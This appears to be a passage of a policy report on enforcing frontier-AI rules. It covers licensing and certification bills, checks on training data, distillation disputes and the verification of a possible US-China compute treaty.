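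The revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have let federal officials suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That version would also have taken precedence over some new state laws. Like the Sanders bill, all of these proposals will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

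A certificate's value depends on who issues it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization would need a federal license and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, contains no such requirements. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This seems likely if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and no authority can disqualify a lax one.

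Government evaluators would avoid that conflict of interest, but there would have to be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for approval before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test each model. It suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The small number of companies also means that certification can start with a few well-staffed teams, whereas a search for hidden clusters has to cover a whole country.

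### Published weights and foreign models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek-V3's public weights, for example, take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which would fit in the memory of nine H100s. An authority could withdraw the model's certificate, but people who had downloaded it would still have their copies.

Certification of an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The assessor would have to consider what the model could do after strangers had altered it. Fine-tuning can take very little hardware, and even a small change might remove safeguards, so a model could reasonably pass as a monitored service but fail as a public download.

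The authority could enforce certification against some foreign developers. A Chinese company that wants to sell its model in the United States would need approval, like an American one, and the authority could fine it or block its sales if it didn't get approval. The authority would have less leverage over a foreign company that only publishes its weights, because that company has no American sales to block.

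The authority could still forbid American cloud providers from hosting an uncertified foreign model, since refusing to deploy unlicensed models is one of the enforcement roles that Heim and colleagues propose. This would probably keep the model out of large commercial services, whose owners would risk a lot by breaking the rule. It would do little to stop a private user who rents two servers, because the provider would not normally know which model a small customer was running.

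Approval before training is even harder to require abroad. If a developer rents American chips, the provider can refuse service, and the United States already attaches conditions to exported chips that serve Chinese companies. It could in principle add certification to those conditions. But a developer that trains on Huawei chips in China needs neither an American provider nor an American export license. Heim and colleagues conclude that many countries need to take part in their scheme, because developers may otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

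### Does licensing favor large firms?

Critics argue that licensing protects leading companies. These companies can more easily afford to comply, which was David Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ threshold. They can also influence the standards and then use them to keep out rivals.

The companies' lobbying makes the suspicion understandable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit, in 2023. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company has also endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

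Supporters reply that a law can exempt smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version requires a developer to publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It requires assessment by a licensed verification organization only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Heim and colleagues likewise expect customer checks to have little effect on competition, because they would apply to computing jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

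This is a good answer to the worry about startups, but it creates gaps in enforcement. The duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion on models for its own use, sell almost nothing and avoid them. A startup could also train a very capable model and avoid the duties, because its spending could stay well below $1 billion. If it spread the cost of its hardware over five years, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for only about $90 million of its spending, before electricity, staff and experiments.

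Basing the duties on the size of the training run would close both gaps, but a startup whose run exceeded the threshold would need help with the cost. Free government evaluations would provide much of that help.

Anthropic's draft is also some evidence against the idea that large companies want strict licensing to shut out competitors. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. At least in this case, a leading developer asked for a system that would make it hard to deny anyone certification, including Anthropic itself. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

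## Could limits on training data be enforced?

A data limit restricts what a developer may train a model on. Inspectors can't enforce it by tracking the data, which is free to copy and easy to carry. But training requires chips, and if inspectors already monitor a cluster, they can demand the training data and check that it produced the model. In tests on small models, this check caught several kinds of false claims about the data. Its designers acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of undeclared data, which is what many data rules are meant to prevent.

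### What the limits cover

Some data limits are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Others protect the people or companies that produced the data, or a country's lead over its rivals.

| Data | Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sequences | Biden's executive order required developers to report runs above 10²³ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Copyrighted works | The EU's AI Act requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | In force since August 2025 |
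| Personal data | A US Justice Department rule restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries | In force since April 2025 |
| Training data for foreign developers | Congress would examine sales to Chinese laboratories | Recommended by two House committees |
| Other models' outputs | H.R. 8283 would sanction foreign companies that copy American models | Bill; lapses on January 3, 2027, unless it passes |
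| Synthetic data | A treaty could cap the share of AI-generated training data | Research proposal |

Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences: 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. A run that size needs only 32 H100s for 90 days, so outsiders would have had little chance of detecting one. Even if they had measured its power use, they could not have told whether the training data was biological sequences or text.

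The European summary describes a developer's main sources but doesn't list every work, so an author can't use it to check whether a particular book was in the training data.

Limits on synthetic data may become more important as developers run out of human writing. According to Lawfare, Epoch AI expects developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032.

### Why data is harder to police than chips

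The Pile, a collection of text that Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2020, takes up 800 GB and fits on a portable drive. A frontier model needs far more text, but storing it is still easy. At about 4 bytes per token, the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take up:

17 trillion × 4 bytes = 68 TB

Three 24-terabyte hard drives could hold all of the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that text in 90 days would take 3,200 H100s, 3 MW of power and about $180 million of equipment and buildings.

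The theft of a dataset is harder to notice than the theft of a chip because the owner still has the original. Chips have serial numbers, and some can prove their identity to a remote server, but a text file has no such identifier, and even slight rewording changes its hash. Copies of a single leaked dataset could supply every laboratory in a country.

The most valuable data can be very compact. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how someone used an application. Ten thousand records would cost up to 30 million yuan, or roughly $4 million. If each took up a megabyte, they would all fit on a cheap memory card.

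Training data can also get out without being sold. Mercor, an American company that hires experts to produce training data, suffered a 4 TB leak, according to Huxiu, though the leaked data may not all have been training data. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry 4 TB in about nine hours. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* suggests that the breach could help explain why America's advantage in specialized data is vanishing.

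### Proof of training data

A developer that trains on a large monitored cluster can't easily hide the run, so an authority could require it to log the data as well. The harder part is checking that the log is true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to do this, which they call proof of training data. It extends the checks on declared runs in Shavit's earlier system:

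1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset and combines these with a random number to produce a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. **Train.** The developer saves regular checkpoints of the model.
3. **Disclose.** The developer supplies the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. **Test memorization.** Inspectors take a sample of the data and check whether the model remembers each item best just after it supposedly trained on it.
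5. **Measure changes.** Inspectors look for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
6. **Re-run.** Inspectors repeat the suspicious stretches of training, and perhaps a few others chosen at random, and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed is there to stop a developer from inventing a training history for a finished model. Without it, the developer could claim that training began with weights close to the final ones, or craft data that pushed the weights in a convenient direction. With the seed, changing even one bit of the data completely changes the order of the data, so the developer can't fit a false dataset to the model afterward.

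*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a similar trick. A developer could train first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's data, and declare only the second stage. Fixing the starting weights makes this harder because the declared run would have to begin from an untrained model.

The memorization test uses a simple score:

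memorization = average loss on unseen data − loss on the item

After a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better (with lower loss) than similar passages it hasn't seen. This difference in loss jumps at the next checkpoint, then gradually shrinks.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training. They then simulated several ways of lying:

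| What the developer does | What inspectors find |
|---|---|
| Joins parts of two runs to hide some of the data | A sudden change in the weights and no memory of earlier declared data |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No normal pattern of memorization |
| Omits 5%, 50% or 95% of the data from a stretch of training | Too many declared items that the model does not remember |
| Adds 5% computer code, or 50% more ordinary text, to one stretch | Nothing in the memorization test, but a large change in the weights and a failed re-run |

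The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training when inspectors sample 1% of the data. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 42 H100s running for 90 days. Re-running parts of the training takes more compute on top of that, and inspectors need hardware that can reproduce the developer's setup.

The result is promising, but the GPT-2 run took only about 6.5×10¹⁸ FLOP by the standard formula. A run at the EU's threshold would be about 1.5 million times larger. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

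### What the proof misses

Inspectors can't test whether a model remembers data they don't know about. To find undeclared data, they have to look for large changes in the weights and re-run parts of the training. A developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few stretches of training could escape both checks.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, and the developer adds a little forbidden data to 20 of them. If the additions leave no visible jump, inspectors have to choose stretches at random. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, they would need to re-run about 140 stretches, which would take about 14% as much computation as the original run. They would still have to distinguish the effect of a small addition from ordinary hardware variation.

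Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations, because a single work can be too small a share of the training data. A 100,000-word book is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 130 million of a 17-trillion-token dataset. An undeclared library of a million books would be much easier to detect.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because much of the data is generated during the run. Shavit's system has trouble with reinforcement learning for the same reason.

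A trusted cluster could run the checks without showing inspectors the data. To enforce a limit on training data, a program on that cluster would also have to examine the files' contents, because a hash does not show whether a file contains a forbidden virus.

### Reviewing the contents

Even an accurate log doesn't establish whether the data breaks a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists reviewing training data among 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier research. An agreement might limit the amount of synthetic data, the models that may generate it or the subjects the data covers. Scher thinks the methods for proving what data a developer used need more research before anyone can rely on them.

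Inspectors could use software that recognizes AI-written text to look for synthetic data. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, it would flag 170 billion tokens in a dataset of 17 trillion tokens written entirely by humans. Inspectors could allow for that error when enforcing a 20% cap on synthetic data, but they couldn't enforce a complete ban this way because every honest developer would appear to break it.

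Scher also gives the example of capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. This limit looks more practical because code is fairly easy to recognize. But 5% of 17 trillion tokens is 850 billion, about four times as much text as the whole Pile. Scher would combine the cap with tests of the model's research ability, but notes that current tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

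These reviews cover only monitored chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for the whole system, although reviews would at least stop a secret project from using the largest clusters for its final training run. Reviews would limit the secret use of forbidden data in the same way, but only if using that data requires a large cluster.

Training a model on forbidden data often doesn't require a large run. If someone downloaded an open model with 30 billion parameters and trained it further on a billion tokens of forbidden text, the training would take 1.8×10²⁰ FLOP by the standard formula. One server with eight H100s could complete it in about 16 hours. Enforcement of a data rule can therefore rely on the amount of hardware that a large initial run uses, but small later runs use too little for this to work.

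### Could existing law stop sales to China?

Sales of training data are easier to regulate than its use, since they involve known companies and contracts. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that US policymakers have focused on chips and ignored the companies that supply data. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor produce specialized data for AI laboratories, which can no longer get all they need from the open internet. Dagher argues that the government can use existing law to stop American companies from selling this data to Chinese laboratories.

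The trade appears to be substantial. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. The sourcing is weak, because the figure came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to Chinese laboratories, but the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied.

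Some of the data consists of reinforcement-learning environments, which give a model tasks in a simulated workplace and grade its performance. Mercor reported that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks raised its success rate from 16% to 27% on a separate set of 480 tasks. This suggests that a small amount of good data can make a noticeable difference, though Mercor's account doesn't show that Alibaba bought the training tasks.

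Dagher's legal claim is plausible. According to Just Security, existing export rules can cover AI outputs but were designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. The sale of a finished dataset fits that description well, unlike the use of a chatbot. The Justice Department's rule on personal data also shows that the government can restrict data sales to China. But Just Security says the responsible agencies have given no authoritative guidance on AI outputs, so a vendor could reasonably ask for clearer rules before facing a penalty.

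The US government can also use its contracts as leverage. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a critical article from Chinese state media, reports that Representative Michael McCaul warned vendors they must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. One of the vendors earned only about 2% of its quarterly revenue in China. A company with so little at stake would probably give up its Chinese customers.

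Preventing copying would be much harder. Forbes describes standard datasets that a vendor can sell to several buyers. If a buyer in a third country passed one to a Chinese laboratory, the vendor might not notice, because it would still have its own copy. A ban also could not recall data that Chinese laboratories already have.

Vendors could make each customer's copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. They could also check whether an open Chinese model had memorized unusual items planted in the data. But memorization fades as training continues, and a buyer could remove or reword the marked items. These methods might help prove a violation without doing much to prevent one.

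A ban would probably be most effective against ongoing work for Chinese laboratories, such as custom tasks written by American experts. Its effect might not last long, because China is developing its own suppliers. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, and estimates that comparable Chinese companies are roughly six months to a year behind American ones.

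Congress has so far moved cautiously. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found in November that American companies were helping to supply data for Chinese models. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) reports that the committees recommended that Congress examine the sales. Fenkell works for Scale, which has a policy of not selling to Chinese laboratories and would benefit if its competitors lost those customers. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) had earlier proposed that BIS monitor the industry. Monitoring would be a sensible start, since the government can't enforce a ban without knowing who buys the data.

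### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, also lets a developer take data from a competitor without permission. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens this way from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026).

Five billion tokens take up only about 20 GB and would cost $50,000 at $10 per million tokens. Only the company that runs the original model is likely to notice the copying while it happens, by spotting suspicious accounts and patterns of requests. Congressional testimony by Mahmood describes developers using fraudulent accounts in breach of American companies' terms of service. The House committees add that the developers used proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

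The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify and sanction foreign companies that copy models this way, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Sanctions could hurt a company that needs foreign customers or chips, but they would depend on evidence from the American developers. If a provider blocked one account, the same customer might soon use another.

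These controls don't work on models whose weights are public, because users can run the models on their own chips and generate as much training data as they like without a provider seeing the requests.

There is also little agreement on what the rule should be. China's commerce ministry says many American companies have also distilled Chinese models, as Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington defends American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use but treats Chinese training on American outputs as an attack. The fraudulent accounts do distinguish the two cases. A rule against fraud would be easier to defend than one giving AI companies a general right to control what others learn from their models' answers.

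### Does removing dangerous data work?

Enforcing a data limit, even perfectly, would help little if models acquired the dangerous ability anyway. The best evidence that a limit might prevent this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models knew much less about the subject but performed normally on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

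However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it. These models were also small, and more capable ones might work out some of the facts missing from their training data.

Evidence from models trained on genetic sequences is less reassuring. The developers of Evo 2, released in 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that further training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans made the model better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The model also became better at identifying coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance.

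Scher also judges that data filtering still has significant robustness problems. Filtering seems most useful when the missing data is hard to obtain, because someone who already has the data can train the model on it later with very little hardware. Many viral genomes have been in public databases for years, so restricting access to new and unusually dangerous experimental results would be more useful than trying to withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied.

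## Would limits hold between rival states?

If an American company refuses to admit an inspector, a judge can issue a warrant, and if it lies about its electricity use, the inspector can check the utility's records. These tools fail when the party under inspection is a government, which can deny access, declare a site a military secret, and order its utilities and chipmakers to falsify their records. It can also imprison an engineer who talks to foreigners.

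The United States and China could probably check each other well enough to make a very large secret training run risky, but not well enough to enforce the lowest limits researchers have proposed. Neither had agreed to any limit by the end of November 2026.

A government is best able to find hidden chips in its own country, but it may be the one hiding them. Chinese authorities, for example, could search sales records, question technicians and raid a building in Shenzhen to find 100 unregistered chips. American officials would have a stronger motive to look, but they would depend on satellites, spies and whatever access China allowed.

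### The fullest draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to solve this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by having each country find its own chips while foreign inspectors watch. This US–China coalition draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, believe companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. They would halt progress toward it, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing AI.

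An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate the work:

1. **Declare.** Within 120 days, each country puts every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site. It gives the technical body a register of these chips and updates it every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
2. **Monitor.** Inspectors continuously check what the chips are doing. If they can't tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
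3. **Approve.** A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP submits its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an official list.
4. **Control production.** Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips, and members normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.
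5. **Restrict research.** Members ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, distributed training and better AI chips.

The third step would let Chinese and American officials veto training runs in each other's countries.

The research limits exist because better algorithms would otherwise make the 10²⁴ limit useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They suggest interviewing these researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. A country would struggle to move hundreds of them into a secret program unnoticed. But Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. AI systems already do part of it at the leading companies.

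A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. The host country has to open the site within 24 hours, but does not have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections in their own territory. This is a serious flaw, because they are the two countries most able to cheat on a large scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, handles this better by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

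The procedure is also slow compared with a small training run. A country accused of a violation has up to five days to explain itself, and getting into the site can take another day. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. The harm would probably be small, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same site would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves time for an inspection.

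### A deal that allows more

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a looser agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it, but the agreement would not cap the size of runs. Daley offers this as a test case for verification, not as a finished proposal.

| | Scher and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|
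| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence | Reduce strategic surprise |
| Large runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Research | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Members | As many countries as possible | United States and China |
| Main reason to cheat | To build a forbidden model | To keep a model secret |

A state would have less reason to cheat on Daley's deal, because it could do the same run legally. But the deal would not prevent any runs, and if one side declared an enormous run, the other might respond with a larger one.

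The deal might not appeal to the leading country either. Daley points out that a government expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would not want to warn its rival. The United States, which has a large lead in AI compute, may well see itself in that position.

### The test-ban talks

The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and inspections created opportunities for spying. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not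 underground.

Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. Negotiators would have to make the same judgment about data centers. Suppose satellite images and other evidence left 200 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which held a secret cluster. If inspectors chose at random, they would have a 1.5% chance of finding it with three inspections, 3.5% with seven, and 10% with the 20 allowed by Scher and colleagues' draft. If better intelligence cut the list to 20 buildings, the same 20 inspections could cover them all, so shortening the list would be more useful than bargaining over the number of inspections.

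Opponents of a full test ban could also point to ways around it, such as setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. The method was real, but nobody could be sure how well it would work in practice, and a cheater might leave other evidence. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every hypothetical evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

Whether some of those objections are sound depends on the limit. For example, the possibility of splitting a run among small sites is a strong argument against a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but a weak one against a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP.

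An AI treaty modeled on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would cover only the training runs that each side could detect without much access, perhaps those of 10²⁷ FLOP and above. It would be easier to agree on than a broader treaty, but it would leave much AI development unrestricted. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground for decades, and AI developers would likewise try to get more out of the runs still allowed.

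In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. That limit never needed adjusting for technical progress, since a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then. A limit on training compute would have to be lowered over time to keep restricting the same capabilities, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

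### Chips compared with weapons

In some respects, AI chips are easier to verify than weapons. A finished warhead fits in a small room, but the hardware for a frontier training run does not, and most of that hardware comes from a few factories.

States have also accepted close monitoring before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile factories for up to thirteen years, and weigh the trucks that came out. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear sites worldwide.

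In other respects, AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A nuclear test sends seismic waves into other countries, while a training run produces no comparable signal. A large data center can also exceed a low limit within hours, so occasional visits to a declared site would be nearly useless.

Chips also have many legitimate uses. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are easy to tell from civilian buildings, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, partly for this reason. A large data center is almost as easy to find as a silo, but its use is as hard to judge as a fermenter's.

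Inspection looks a lot like spying. To rule out a secret run, an inspector needs to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would reveal how much computing the inspected state could mobilize in a crisis. Daley argues that better analysis can make the problem worse, because software that can detect a hidden run from a little data may also be able to extract other secrets from that data. The inspected state then offers less data, and its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access.

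The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centers for the most sensitive computing. It also reports that experts disagreed about building verification into the chips themselves. The most optimistic thought a system good enough for use between states could reach large-scale production in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Two years looks too hopeful, because the more ambitious designs were still on paper in late 2026.

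### What happens after a violation?

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, enforcement would start with a request for an explanation. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans would come before force, except in an emergency. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data center. That member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory.

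The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto a finding against themselves, but the draft also lets any member act alone and use force on credible evidence. In a dispute between the two, they might therefore have few options between a diplomatic complaint and an attack.

Cutting off chip sales would put the most pressure on countries that import all their chips, though their existing chips would keep working for years. A cutoff would be less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips and can retaliate. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

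Efforts to limit nuclear programs have had mixed results. Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015, after several rounds of UN sanctions. The United States and Israel had also reportedly sabotaged its centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. These cases are a weak guide to a confrontation between two nuclear powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

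Whether a threat deters depends on a comparison that the would-be cheater makes. In simplified form, the threat works if:

chance of a response in time × cost of the response > expected gain from cheating

If a state thinks it has a 20% chance of provoking a timely response, the threat will deter it only if the response would do it more than five times as much harm as the gain it hopes for. Sanctions might be enough if that gain were a modest commercial advantage. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting supremacy might run almost any risk. Deterrence would hardly be needed against a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone, since it would see no gain in building it.

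Barnett relies on that second belief, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That seems likely if the other state is small. But an air strike on a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so a threat to launch one is hard to believe. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but a country that had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise.

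Such threats are dangerous even if nobody carries them out. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips at declared sites are easier to disable. A military planner in the threatened state would see those sites as targets, and might want a secret reserve of chips underground. An attacker could also misread the evidence and destroy a data center that served a bank or a hospital.

A strike can also come too late, after the state has trained the model and copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start mild enough to use, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

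### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett sorts the possibilities into four groups and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips or new production | Tricks that defeat monitoring |
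| Compute thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Distributed training; failed research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing or releasing one | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the obstacles that block an agreement today are in the last column. A new government could accept inspections within months, but it could not undo the discovery of a better training method. That is a good reason to prepare before the politics change.

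Some of these developments would also make others more likely. States that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began, making chips harder to track and rivals less willing to sign. The more a country's economy and army depended on AI, the more any restriction would harm them. War between the United States and China would be worse still, since it could end negotiations and push both to build stronger systems.

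The argument is less persuasive about timing. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so the chance to act could end next year or in ten years, or might have passed already. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, and most of the recommended steps are modest compared with a halt. They include giving new chips location checks that owners cannot turn off, and encouraging small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips. Barnett would also have rivals tell each other where their large data centers are.

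Another recommendation is to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections. This would keep chip production concentrated, but it could backfire if applied to China, whose cooperation any agreement would need.

### Where governments stand

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

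Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). That aim is broader than a limit on training, and it commits China to nothing an inspector could check.

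In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks include no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

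Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These are small steps, but they resemble the start of the path that Scher and colleagues outline toward their treaty. That path begins with joint declarations and communication channels, and limits on training come only in the third of six stages. But an incident channel needs no inspectors, so its success would be weak evidence of whether either country would accept inspections.

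The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another possible first step, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would confirm the notice before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Its members are independent scientists, and their advice is not the UN's official position.

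### Would a deal be worth having?

Many people who worry about AI, including Dario Amodei, still consider a halt infeasible. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign the agreement they propose. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that a draft should be ready when they do. This is a fair defense of writing the draft, but it gives no reason to expect both governments to become alarmed at the same time.

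A second objection is that the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit this but think avoiding extinction justifies it. They also think that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than they do could reasonably refuse to give up the lead, especially if they expected great medical and economic benefits from better AI. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it would stop most progress in general-purpose AI.

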